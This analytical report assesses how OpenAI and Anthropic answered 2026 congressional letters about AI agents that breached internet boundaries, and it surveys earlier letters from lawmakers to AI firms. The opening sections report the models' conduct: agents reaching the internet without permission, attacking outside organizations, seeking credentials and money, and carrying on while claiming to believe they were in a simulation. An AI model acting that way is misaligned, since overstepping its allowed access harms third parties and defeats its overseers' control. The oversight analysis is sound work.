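According to Casar, the published sources that OpenAI cited included reviews by the research groups METR and Redwood Research and technical reports by Hugging Face and JFrog, a software company. Several of them had useful information, such as the date of the agents' first breach of OpenAI's internet boundary, May 26, which helps with the timeline in question 1. OpenAI published its main report on August 26, 16 days after the letter and five days before the reply. A requester who only wanted to know what had happened was much better informed by the end of August than at the start.

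Question 4 shows the weakness of this approach. Casar's group asked how many times models had reached the internet without permission. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but gave no number. A reader could easily mistake the footnote for an answer because it includes dates and sounds precise.

Outsiders could check only some of the published material. Casar wrote that the outside investigators could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, so they could not verify OpenAI's account of the breaches in May. Senator Blumenthal's office described another gap in a letter a week later. Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's, and Blumenthal wrote that the researchers' findings suggested OpenAI knew about the site by June. If OpenAI did know by then,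 it had information relevant to question 18 when it wrote to Casar. That question covered other incidents and whether OpenAI had found every unauthorized action.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic replied on time, and its reply seems to have contained more. Casar's (2026) follow-up quotes or describes three specific statements from it. Anthropic said it began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which answers a question about whether the review came before or after the disclosure. It said it had run follow-up experiments on the models' reasoning. It also said its Mythos 5 model had "correctly identified" that publishing a certain software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, and had then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Some of this may already have appeared in Anthropic's July report, so the reply may have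 added fewer than three new facts.

| Questions to Anthropic | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 10 | Silence | Nothing on earlier warnings, or on how often internal models overstepped their limits in the past year |
| 7, 9, 13–17 | Partial answer at best | Casar found something missing from each |
| 1–3, 5, 6, 8, 11, 12 | Not disputed | At least one specific fact, in answer to question 1 |
| Request for logs | Silence | Not supplied, and no reason on record |

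Anthropic also assured the lawmakers that its production safeguards "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". Casar correctly objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate this without the logs. According to Anthropic's own later tests, the automated filters that screen for hacking in one of its released models would have blocked all three attacks, but the safeguards in its coding product would have blocked only two.

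### What arrived by September 15

On September 9, six days before the second deadline, Anthropic published a long assessment of the incidents. It was a public post, but it covered much of what Casar had found missing.

Question 13 was about other incidents and whether the company had found them all. Anthropic added a fourth to its list. It dated from January 2026, and the model was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of tests that also had internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

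For question 15, about a model's attempts to get money, Anthropic explained that the model had tried to use credentials for online payment processors and had looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Both attempts failed. Anthropic also published the full transcript, so outsiders can judge how close the model came to succeeding. The transcript partly meets the request for logs, covering one of the six test runs that made up the three incidents in the August letter.

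The biggest change concerned question 16. In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models kept writing that they believed they were in a simulation. Casar's group asked why anyone should trust what a model writes about its own beliefs, and whether Anthropic had tested those beliefs in any other way. In September Anthropic conceded that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had rerun the Mythos 5 model from points inside the transcript, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

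The letter deserves at most part of the credit for this. Anthropic had already mentioned the experiments in its August reply, had agreed to an outside review by METR, and was under pressure from the press. But the letter's questions were good, and the company answered them publicly within a month.

The assessment left other questions open, including the yearly count requested in question 10. Anthropic had searched for signs of internet access, but Casar's group had also asked about models that obtained credentials or changed their own permissions. On October 9, more than three weeks after the second deadline, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described examples of lesser violations, such as working around a restriction to reach paywalled data. These examples partly answer question 10, but they don't provide a count. Anthropic also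 said that it had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved, which answers part of the question about disclosure.

OpenAI probably sent nothing more by September 15. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, Casar and 19 other House Democrats were still criticizing its August 31 reply when they wrote again on October 29. The new letter was mainly about three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired, and it set a third deadline, November 13. It also returned to question 6, on whether anyone had warned the company. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had told executives, months before the breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. OpenAI had not mentioned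 this in August.

That episode is a good reason to record unanswered questions separately. In early September, question 6 looked like one skipped question out of 23, and Casar's list of missing answers did not include it.

### Where Casar's verdict is fair and where it is harsh

Casar's complaint about the counts is well supported. Both companies had the records, nobody else did, and neither gave even a rough figure. The complaint about how OpenAI had classified its models is at least as strong. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for rating how dangerous a model's abilities are and which safeguards it needs. Casar's group asked what level OpenAI had assigned, when, who decided, and whether the safeguards were in place. OpenAI had publicly designated another model as high risk for cybersecurity in February, so this kind of information is not inherently secret.

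Casar was right that neither company had released the logs. But the request did not specify which records would be enough, and a full set from more than a thousand agents might well include working attack methods and stolen credentials. A better request would have been for one complete transcript from each incident, with passwords and details of unfixed flaws removed. Anthropic's September release shows that this was feasible for at least one incident.

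Some of the criticism is harsher than the August questions justify. Casar complained that OpenAI's published reports described the task prompt and scoring incentives but did not release them. Casar's group had asked OpenAI to "provide in detail" the prompt and incentives, and had said it would accept a detailed description of the model's reasoning instead of the originals. OpenAI's descriptions deserve at least partial credit.

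Anthropic has a similar complaint. Casar listed as unanswered which period, models and kinds of test its review of 141,006 runs had covered, but none of the 17 questions had asked for that. Casar also repeated question 4 with the words "we ask again", though the question had changed. Casar asked in August whether anyone had warned the company of the risk, and in September whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner had noticed unusual activity before July 23 and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The September version is much better because it concerns events that leave records, but Anthropic could fairly say that it was new.

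Casar was right to ask about the 141,006 runs. He wanted to know whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones, and a week later the count had risen to four. Anthropic found the missed transcripts in August, the same month it replied, so it would be worth asking whether it found them before replying.

The overall verdicts are the least useful part of the letters. Casar called both replies insufficient and used the same sentence to accuse each company of not taking the incidents seriously. One company had met the deadline, described its experiments and promised more, while the other was a week late and relied mostly on links. If companies get the same rebuke either way, they have less reason to be forthcoming.

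### The companies' case for withholding

A company can have good reasons for leaving a question unanswered. The most convincing is that the answer would harm someone else. In October Anthropic explained that it had not named the affected organizations because doing so might expose weaknesses in their systems, and because they had asked not to be named. It gave less detail about each case for the same reason. Hugging Face and the other victims of the July incidents might have had similar wishes.

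Answering quickly can also lead to mistakes. Anthropic blamed its mistaken July account on its wish to disclose quickly. Confidently answering "three" to the August question about other incidents would also have been wrong. Two weeks was a short time to produce an accurate count, given that the eventual search covered hundreds of millions of transcripts. A company that gives Congress a wrong number may be accused of lying when it corrects the number.

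The companies also had to consider lawsuits. OpenAI had received the attorneys general's preservation letter a week before Casar wrote, and anything it told a member of Congress could become evidence against it. That gave its lawyers another reason to stick to published material.

These arguments justify withholding exploit details and victims' names, and answering "we don't know yet" to a question about totals, but they don't justify skipping the question. OpenAI could safely have said, "We are still counting, and we expect to have a figure by October," which would have given Casar a date to hold the company to. The legal argument best explains OpenAI's silence on staff warnings, but it would also justify silence on almost every embarrassing fact, and those are the facts oversight is meant to uncover. Legislators should expect this silence but not accept it as an answer.

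### How the scoring rule changes the verdict

The result depends heavily on what counts as one question. Casar told Anthropic that it had failed to fully answer "a majority of the questions". If a numbered question counts as not fully answered when any part is missing, he named 9 of 17, a majority by one question. The ninth is question 16, where he faulted Anthropic for not sharing the results of its experiments, though he had asked only whether it had run any.

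Both letters also have lettered sub-questions. If these are counted separately, Anthropic received 44 questions, of which Casar disputed 11, and OpenAI received 54, of which he had disputed 11 by the end of October. Both replies look fairly complete on this measure.

| Scoring rule | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sent any reply | Yes | Yes |
| Replied by August 24 | No, 7 days late | Yes |
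| Single questions not disputed | 43 of 54 (80%) | 33 of 44 (75%) |
| Numbered questions with no disputed part | 13 of 23 (57%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Numbered questions with a new specific fact on record in the reply | 0 of 23 (0%) | 3 of 17 (18%) |
| The same, adding material published between the letter and September 15 | At least 5 of 23 (22%) | At least 6 of 17 (35%) |
| Three priorities answered in the reply: logs, yearly count, earlier warnings | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

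OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic under rules that count undisputed questions, but lower under rules that count new facts. Counting undisputed questions overstates a company's score if its critic didn't list every fault. Casar introduced both of his lists as examples, so those percentages are upper limits. The new-fact rows are lower limits because they include only facts that Casar, the press or the companies made public.

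The treatment of pointers matters most for OpenAI, and a spokesperson and a critic could honestly report very different figures. OpenAI answered 18 of 23 questions (78 percent) if every pointer counts as an answer, even one with a gap. It answered 13 if a gap disqualifies the question, and none if pointers don't count.

For someone overseeing a company, the last two rows of the table are the most useful. The new-fact row that includes publications shows how much more the public learned after the request, whatever form the information took. The priorities row shows whether the sender got what mattered. The three priorities were chosen after the fact, despite the warning above against doing so, but they are defensible. Casar's group asked for the logs first, the yearly count came first in his complaint to Anthropic, and the answer to the question about warnings turned out to be damaging for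 OpenAI. By October 9, Anthropic had partly met two of the three, with one transcript and a set of examples.

A sender can avoid much of the argument over whether an answer is substantive by asking the company, in the letter, to label each answer as new, already published (with the page and paragraph), withheld (with the reason) or not yet known (with the expected date).

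## How often companies have answered letters from Congress

Companies usually answer letters from Congress about AI, but they often leave out the figure or document the sender most wanted. Both companies replied to Casar's letters of August 2026, for example, but neither included the logs or the yearly count.

The table below lists those two letters alongside earlier and later ones. A company marked "Unknown" may have answered privately.

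| Date | Sender | Asked | Replied | What the replies contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Senator Markey | Meta | Yes, 7 days late | A fact about training on teenagers' data; nothing on whether research existed |
| May 2024 | Senator Warner | 24 companies | 20 (early press reports counted 19) | Policies and tools in detail, little on results |
| July 2024 | Senator Schatz and four others | OpenAI | Yes, in 9 days | Promises about computing power and former employees |
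| Summer 2024 | Senator Grassley | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown |
| September 2025 | Senator Markey | Meta | Unknown | Unknown |
| November 2025 | Senator Blackburn | Google | Disputed | Nothing meaningful, according to Blackburn |
| December 2025 | Senators Britt, Schatz and others | 8 companies | Unknown | Unknown |
| December 2025 | Senators Hawley and Hassan, on scams | Not counted here | Unknown | Unknown |
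| January 2026 | Senator Markey, on chatbot advertising | Not counted here | Unknown | Unknown |
| March 2026 | Senator Warner | 17 companies | No rate possible, because he asked no questions | At least three companies had published election plans by June |
| August 2026 | Representative Casar and others | OpenAI, Anthropic | Both, one of them 7 days late | Mostly published material from OpenAI, some new facts from Anthropic |

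### Warner's letters on the elections accord

In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, technology companies signed a voluntary commitment, the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections. On May 14, Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent every signatory the same nine questions about what it was doing to keep that commitment and gave them ten days to answer. *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2024) includes the letter and lists 26 recipients. Microsoft owns two of them, GitHub and LinkedIn, and covered both in its own reply, leaving 24 companies to answer.

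Warner published the replies in August. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024) links to 20 replies and names four companies that sent none: Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota. Washington Technology's *Major tech companies pledge efforts to monitor AI-based content* reported 19 replies out of 24. The reply it left out is probably from ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software, because that file name includes August 8, a day after the date on Warner's press release.

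Even in this well-documented case, the reply rate therefore depends on the counting method. It is 79 percent with 19 replies and 83 percent with 20. Counting GitHub and LinkedIn separately gives 77 percent if they are treated as silent or 85 percent if they are treated as covered.

Most of the companies that didn't reply had little to do with the subject. Gen sells antivirus software and NetApp sells data storage. Inflection had built large language models, but Microsoft had hired most of its staff that March. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all answered.

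Warner's letter was also easy to answer. The companies had made a public promise three months earlier, the senator had praised them for it, and silence would have looked like backing out. His committee could hold hearings and seek subpoenas. A lab that receives an accusing letter from a member of the minority party has less reason to reply, so 83 percent is probably a high estimate for letters in general.

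Most of the replies that can be dated were late. Anthropic met the May 24 deadline, judging by the file name of its letter, but OpenAI was five days late, Google ten, X 14 and Meta 18. Meta's 2023 reply to Markey, OpenAI's reply to the five senators and the two replies to Casar bring the total to nine letters, six of which were between five and 18 days late. ElevenLabs's reply would be a tenth, about 11 weeks late. A sender should probably wait three weeks past a deadline before telling reporters that a company ignored the letter.

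### One question across five replies

In his second question, Warner asked each company what public education work it had started in countries holding elections that year, what the "engagement rate" had been, and how it was telling users about its new tools. The engagement rate is the most useful of the three for scoring, because the answer should be a number.

Five of the published replies come from companies that run large platforms or build leading models. Meta (2024), Microsoft and Google (Isakowitz, 2024) answered Warner's questions one by one, although Google merged the second and third. OpenAI (Makanju, 2024) and X (Fernández, 2024) sent general letters that did not follow his numbering.

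| Company | Education work for the 2024 elections | Engagement rate | Nearest figure in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes, such as support for a fact-checking group in India | No | Users saw its US election panels over 4 billion times in 2020 and its panels and announcements over 2 billion times in 2022 |
| Meta | Yes, such as links to official voting information | No | Nearly 100 fact-checking partners |
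| Microsoft | Yes, such as a deepfake awareness campaign in all 27 EU countries | No | A forecast of nearly 1,000 participants in its briefings for political campaigns |
| OpenAI | Yes, such as pointing ChatGPT users to official voting websites | No | None |
| X | Partly, mainly webinars for election officials | No | Users saw its Community Notes over 9 billion times in four months |

All five companies in this group replied. Four gave a clear answer about their education work, but none gave an engagement rate, so Warner's letters failed completely if judged by that number alone.

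Warner is partly to blame, because he did not say whether "engagement rate" meant the share of people who saw a message, clicked on it or finished a course. Some of the campaigns were also only weeks old. But a company could have picked a definition or written that it was too early to measure, and none of the five did either. At least some of the data could be counted, since OpenAI reported after the election that about a million ChatGPT responses in the month before it had sent people to the voting website Makanju mentioned in her letter.

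Community Notes lets volunteers add context to misleading posts. X's figure is current and large, but Fernández did not say how many of the notes concerned AI-generated election content. He also cited outside research that found users repost a post 61 percent less often after a note appears on it, but that finding covers misleading posts of every kind.

His letter also complicates a criticism from Matthew Mittelsteadt, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, who read the replies for CyberScoop's *Tech giants reveal plans to combat AI-fueled election antics*. Mittelsteadt said he had looked for "a number, any number" showing how much the companies' efforts were affecting the threat, and found none. He is right about AI-generated election material. The replies do include other numbers, such as Meta's 40,000 safety and security staff and the 150,000 security keys that Google had given away, but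 these measure the companies' effort rather than its effect.

Companies did no better on a question that needed only a yes or a no. Warner asked companies with social media or other distribution platforms whether they would commit to a common database of content that breaks their rules. Meta wrote a paragraph about working with its peers but gave no decision. Microsoft described existing databases for child abuse and terrorist material, and said that these depend on clear shared definitions of the harm. Microsoft did not refuse, although this sounds like a reason to do so. Fernández did not mention the database.

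The companies did best on the seventh question, about how victims of impersonation could report it. Microsoft had built a website where candidates could report deepfakes of themselves, and it explained who could use the site and for what. X linked to its impersonation form. Meta described its ordinary reporting tools but did not say whether public figures had separate ones.

The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, compared each letter with the accord's eight commitments instead of with Warner's questions. One commitment, to raise public awareness, is close to the subject of his second question. The center marked the Amazon, Anthropic, Arm and ElevenLabs letters as not addressing that commitment, and credited Adobe for its media-literacy materials.

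That looks harsh on Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Warner that the company was redirecting users with election questions to official voting information. OpenAI did much the same and received credit for it in the table above. The difference comes from how the coders scored the companies, and would disappear if both coders used one written rule about what counts as education.

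### What Warner made of the replies

Warner thanked the companies for "thoughtful engagement" but saw a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing on enforcement" of their rules against misuse. He also saw little sustained work with local media and election officials, few clear channels for reporting impersonation, and no strong system for sharing information between companies.

The complaints about reporting channels and information sharing match his questions well, but the complaint about enforcement doesn't. He didn't ask in any of the nine questions how many people enforced a policy, how many accounts a company had suspended or how much it spent on enforcement. A tenth question requesting those three figures would have given the companies a fair chance to answer and made an evasion obvious.

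Press coverage made the replies look both better and worse than they were. Washington Technology reported in its headline that the companies had pledged efforts, but much of what they sent Warner described existing policies. CyberScoop quoted X's Fernández as writing that companies had not yet added identifying signals to audio and video generators at the same scale as to image generators, but that sentence is in Meta's letter. Anyone scoring replies should read the letters themselves, which Warner posted.

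The replies also seem to have reached other officials slowly. On the day Warner published them, according to Washington Technology, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said she had not yet seen them and expected to meet the companies in the coming weeks. The companies had written most of the replies two months earlier, and the election was less than 100 days away.

How well a company describes its work doesn't establish whether it kept the accord, because a company may do work it describes vaguely or stop work it describes well.

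### OpenAI's nine-day reply and its promises

On July 22, 2024, Brian Schatz and four other senators sent OpenAI a letter with 12 questions about its safety and employment practices (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Reporters had recently described safety staff leaving and exit agreements that stopped former employees from criticizing the company. The deadline was August 13. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31. His reply was the fastest in the table and one of the few to arrive before the deadline.

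Kwon's main promise was that OpenAI would uphold its commitment to put 20 percent of its computing resources into safety research over several years. It is unclear what that means in practice. In July 2023 OpenAI had pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024. The senators' letter linked to a Fortune article from that month, which reported that OpenAI had never fulfilled the pledge.

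The senators asked about 20 percent of OpenAI's "computing resources" without giving a date. Because OpenAI keeps adding data centers, that is far more than 20 percent of what it had in July 2023. In his reply, Kwon went back to the smaller base, the resources OpenAI had secured by then, but he described the purpose as AI safety in general, which is broader than the dissolved team's work. His version lets OpenAI count many kinds of work toward a fixed and comparatively small total.

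The wording of the question also let OpenAI avoid giving a number. The senators asked for a description of the company's steps if it planned to honor the pledge, and for the percentage only if it did not. OpenAI answered yes, so it did not have to give the percentage, which outsiders could have tracked from year to year. It does not seem to have published a figure since, and the four years run until July 2027. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it is keeping the pledge. The senators should have asked for the percentage in either case, along with the total it was a percentage of.

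OpenAI also promised not to enforce agreements that bar current and former employees from criticizing it, except where both sides had agreed not to criticize each other. Outsiders can check this more easily, because an employee threatened with enforcement could tell a reporter. The exception weakens the promise, though, because OpenAI can propose a mutual agreement to anyone who leaves.

The senators also asked OpenAI to commit to removing any terms that would let it exclude critics from company-organized share sales, which are often the only way employees of a private company can sell their shares. Kwon replied that OpenAI had never canceled anyone's vested equity. That is true, but it doesn't address access to the sales. Employees who keep their shares but can't sell them still have a strong reason not to criticize the company.

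Follow-through was best on government testing. The senators asked whether OpenAI would let US agencies test its next foundation model before release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then posted that the company was working on an early-access agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. OpenAI and the institute announced a signed agreement on August 29, less than a month after the company's reply. The letter probably did little to bring about the agreement, because talks had already started, but it may have hastened the announcement.

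Kwon also assured the senators that employees had ways to raise safety concerns and pointed to a new safety and security committee. Two years later Blumenthal and Casar's group were still asking about both.

Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, was pressing OpenAI over its employment agreements at the same time. Grassley (2024) asked for a copy of any revised agreement, the number of employees who had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and the records for each request. These questions were harder to answer with a statement of principle. His staff had already asked for records in conversations on July 19 and July 29, so the letter was at least a third attempt. OpenAI's answer to Grassley, if it sent one, would be the best test of Kwon's assurances.

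### The question that Meta left out

On September 27, 2023, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent Meta six questions about its plan to put AI chatbots into its social media apps. In the fifth, Markey (2023) asked whether the company had researched the social and emotional effects of chatbots on younger users, and asked for the research if it existed and an explanation if it didn't.

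Two years later, Markey (2025) wrote that Meta had "ignored that question". Meta (2023) did reply to the letter, on October 25, a week after the deadline, though some later writers misread Markey as saying that it had not. The reply was more than six pages long and had a response under every number. Under the fifth, Meta listed six safeguards, including new tools for parents and a guide for teenagers, and said that it regularly consulted advisory councils on youth and safety, but it never said whether the research existed.

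The reply was still useful. Markey had also asked Meta to commit to not training its chatbots on young users' data. Meta declined, writing that it had to "build models on data from teens, as well as adults". Markey quoted that sentence in his 2025 letter as proof that the company trained on what teenagers typed. Reporters and legislators can use such an admission for years, which is a good reason to send written questions even when the company evades the most important one.

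Meta also gave an informative answer on advertising. It said it had no specific plans to put ads in its chatbots' replies, but might use people's conversations with them to personalize ads elsewhere. In October 2025 it announced that it would start doing so that December. Markey sent his letters on chatbot advertising in January 2026.

Markey reasoned in 2025 that Meta was either hiding its research or not doing any. Asking Meta directly which was true, in a one-line question in November 2023, would have made the gap in its answer much harder to miss. He repeated his original wording nearly two years later, after Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. He also asked for the document by its title, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, a request Meta could not plausibly answer with a list of safeguards.

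### Letters from late 2025 and 2026

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained to Google in 2025 that its Gemma model had invented criminal allegations against her. In a second letter that November, she criticized the company for failing to respond meaningfully, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). Her wording leaves unclear whether Google replied vaguely or not at all. Google had already withdrawn Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, so her complaint seems to have changed the company's conduct without getting her a satisfactory answer.

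Senators Britt and Schatz signed a letter on model disclosures in December 2025. Counting the replies would not show much about whether it worked. The senators wanted a commitment, but a company could act on it without replying, or reply warmly and change nothing. Comparing what each company published with its models before and after the letter would be a better test, though the vague wording of the request makes even that hard to judge.

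Hawley and Hassan's letter on scams and Markey's on advertising, like Grassley's, got public attention when the senators sent them, but no tally of replies like Warner's seems to have followed.

Warner took a different approach before the 2026 midterm elections. On March 16, he sent companies a list of 16 measures, such as attaching visible labels to AI-generated media and sharing detection tools with news organizations (Warner, 2026). The 17 recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). He asked no questions and set no deadline, and wrote only that he would welcome a public commitment, so a company's silence would not count as a failure to answer.

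Twelve weeks later, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reviewed what companies had made public. OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a plan, and Google seemed to have updated its elections page. Meta's statement covered labeling AI content but not safeguards for the company's own models. Microsoft did not appear to have updated its 2024 material, and xAI had no clear elections policy.

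That makes three companies out of 17, or four with Meta, though Bernard did not examine every recipient. He also did not claim that the letter caused any of the statements, and companies publish election plans in most election years. The 2024 letter, which had nine questions, produced 20 documents that anyone can compare. The 2026 letter produced nothing similar, even though Warner's list of measures was more specific than his earlier questions.

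### Why nobody knows the true rate

In the rows with known outcomes, companies replied to 24 of 28 requests, or 86 percent. This figure is misleading because 24 of the 28 requests came from Warner's 2024 letters. Markey's 2025 letters and those from Grassley, Blackburn, and Britt and Schatz add 11 requests with unclear outcomes. With these included, the rate would be 62 percent if none of those companies replied and 90 percent if all of them did. Including Hawley and Hassan's letter and Markey's 2026 letters would widen the range.

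Senators have more reason to announce a letter than to publish the reply. The letter makes news the day they send it, while the reply usually comes weeks later, runs to several pages and may undercut the accusation. A satisfied senator may drop the subject, but an annoyed one writes again and announces it. The public record therefore probably overrepresents bad replies.

Even a published reply can be hard to find. Meta's 2023 reply to Markey is on his website, but a footnote in his 2025 letter cites it as "on file with office", so a reader who checked only the footnote might think it was private.

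Some requests leave no public trace. Grassley's staff asked OpenAI for records in two conversations before he sent his letter, and outsiders know about these only because he mentioned them. Follow-up calls after a letter can also stay out of public view, even though a company may give its most useful answers in them. Warner (2023) wrote to Anthropic in August to welcome its new voluntary commitments, and recalled that he had written in April to urge it to prioritize security. Both letters are hard to score, because he might have expected only a polite acknowledgment.

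A reply is also weak evidence of how a company will treat a more demanding request. X answered Warner's questions in June 2024. At his hearing on election threats that September, Warner complained that X would not send a representative, according to a transcript by Rev (2024). A company can answer a letter with a few hours of staff time, while an executive at a hearing has to answer follow-up questions in public.

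### What the record on federal agencies adds

Researchers know much more about how federal agencies treat Congress than about how companies do. Agencies log the letters and calls they receive from legislators, and researchers can obtain the logs under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Who Polices the Administrative State?* (2018), the political scientist Kenneth Lowande used logs from 16 agencies and found that committee roles and local interests explained who contacted an agency much better than ideological disagreement did.

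*Politicization and Responsiveness in Executive Agencies* (Lowande, 2019) analyzed more than 24,000 requests from legislators to 13 agencies between 2007 and 2017. Agencies prioritized policy requests from members of the majority party. Agencies with more political appointees were less responsive overall, and least responsive to legislators from outside the president's party. These findings are about priority, so they don't give a reply rate to compare with the 86 percent.

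The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, tracks its recommendations and reports the share that agencies carried out within four years, usually 70 to 80 percent. The figure is useful because the office decides in advance what counts as a recommendation, keeps the list itself and checks the result. No congressional office seems to do this for its letters to AI companies.

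Agencies' record of answering Congress is a poor guide to how AI labs will behave. Congress sets agencies' budgets and the Senate confirms their leaders, so agencies have reasons to reply even to members they have no legal duty to answer. Labs depend less on Congress. Many requests to agencies also concern a constituent's benefits or paperwork, which an official can answer without admitting a mistake, whereas a lab answering questions about a security breach may have to admit one.

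Lowande's finding about the majority party may apply to AI labs, since their lawyers also have reason to consider who could follow up with a subpoena. The table can't confirm this, because Markey, Warner and Schatz were all in the Senate majority when they got replies in 2023 and 2024, but Casar's group got replies from both companies while in the minority.

The lack of logs is the easiest difference to fix. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover companies or Congress, but a senator's office could keep a public page listing each letter, its deadline and the date of any reply, with a link to the reply. Companies could do the same. According to the Brennan Center, Adobe already publishes a yearly report on government requests, and a lab could include letters from legislators in a similar report.

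## Checking whether companies kept their voluntary commitments

A voluntary commitment can serve as a standing information request, because once a company has promised a government something, anyone may ask at any time whether it has delivered. But most commitments come without numbered questions, a deadline or an official assigned to read the answers, so whoever wants to check one has to add those things.

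### Turning a promise into a checklist

The auditor should start by saving the exact text with its date, since both the government and the companies revise these documents. In July 2023 the White House announced eight commitments from seven AI companies, on subjects from security testing to watermarks. They covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A company well behind the leaders would have committed to almost nothing under the July wording but to a good deal under the September wording. Companies revise their own documents even more often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety framework, five of them from 2026.

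Next, the auditor splits the text into yes-or-no questions and, before looking at any company, writes down what evidence would count as a yes. Each question needs a due date for the promise and a cutoff date for evidence. Many promises have no due date, but six months after signing is a reasonable substitute. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, suggest that companies publish a report on each commitment at about that point.

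The marks for scoring a letter don't suit a promise, because the auditor now wants to know what the company did, whatever it wrote. These six work better:

| Mark | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Kept | Evidence shows that the company did everything in the item |
| Partly kept | Evidence shows that it did some of it |
| No evidence | Outsiders can't tell either way |
| Broken | Evidence shows that the company did not do it |
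| Dropped | The company withdrew or rewrote the promise |
| Not applicable | The company does nothing that the promise covers |

A lack of evidence that a company kept a commitment doesn't show that the company broke it, though auditors often treat the two as the same. For example, a company that guards its model weights well but doesn't say so looks the same from outside as one that barely guards them. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run it.

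Two people should score separately, as with letters. The company should then see the draft marks and have a couple of weeks to send corrections. This step is an ordinary information request, with a deadline and a short list of gaps to fill.

### One promise from start to finish

In the second White House commitment, companies promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Google signed it in July 2023.

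The phrase "work toward" is hard to audit because a single meeting would satisfy it. An auditor has to choose a firmer test that is still a fair reading, such as whether Google had given a US government body non-public information about the risks of one of its models by December 31, 2024. A signed agreement, a statement from the agency, or a dated account by Google that names the recipient would count. Published reports would not, since officials can read those anyway. Membership in a group where sharing might happen would not count either, and all 16 companies that eventually signed the commitments belonged to such a group, the US AI Safety Institute Consortium.

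Google did offer evidence. For the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), researchers wrote in December 2024 to the signatories of the elections accord and asked those that had also made the White House commitments about both. The center published the emails it received, starting with one from Amazon's Ellen Schrantz (2025). Google answered on January 17, 2025, a day late, and listed five things under this commitment:

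| What Google listed | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Tools and resources for a National Science Foundation research pilot | Help for a government project, but no information about risks |
| Signing the Seoul safety commitments | Another promise |
| Work on deployment guidance with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit | Advice for the whole industry |
| Work on a safety benchmark with MLCommons, an industry group | A shared test |
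| A contest to find blind spots in how image generators handle harmful requests | Cooperation with outside researchers |

A couple of these activities might earn a mark for sharing with other companies, but none shows Google telling a government something new, so the mark here is "no evidence". Wang and colleagues used nearly the same test and passed only OpenAI and Anthropic, because both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. An agreement only permits sharing, so the institute's published tests of both companies' models in late 2024 are better evidence that sharing took place.

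Google may well have told officials a lot in private, and a company sometimes lacks the authority to reveal what it has shared with a government. The follow-up question should therefore avoid the content altogether:

> On which dates between July 21, 2023 and December 31, 2024 did Google give a US government body non-public information about a dangerous capability of one of its models, and which body received it each time? You don't need to describe the information. If there were none, please say so.

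The agency could confirm a date without revealing anything else, and a confirmed date would change the mark to "kept". If Google answered that there were no such dates, the mark would be "broken" on the auditor's reading, although Google could fairly reply that it had only promised to work toward sharing. If Google didn't answer, the mark would stay at "no evidence", with the date of the question next to it so that the next auditor could start from there.

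### How 16 companies scored on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues checked companies against all eight commitments. They drew 30 yes-or-no items word for word from the text and applied them to the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and to Apple, which signed in July 2024, for a total of 480 marks. They accepted only material that the companies themselves had published by December 31, 2024, and excluded leaks and press reports. Two authors marked every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6 percent. The whole team settled the disagreements.

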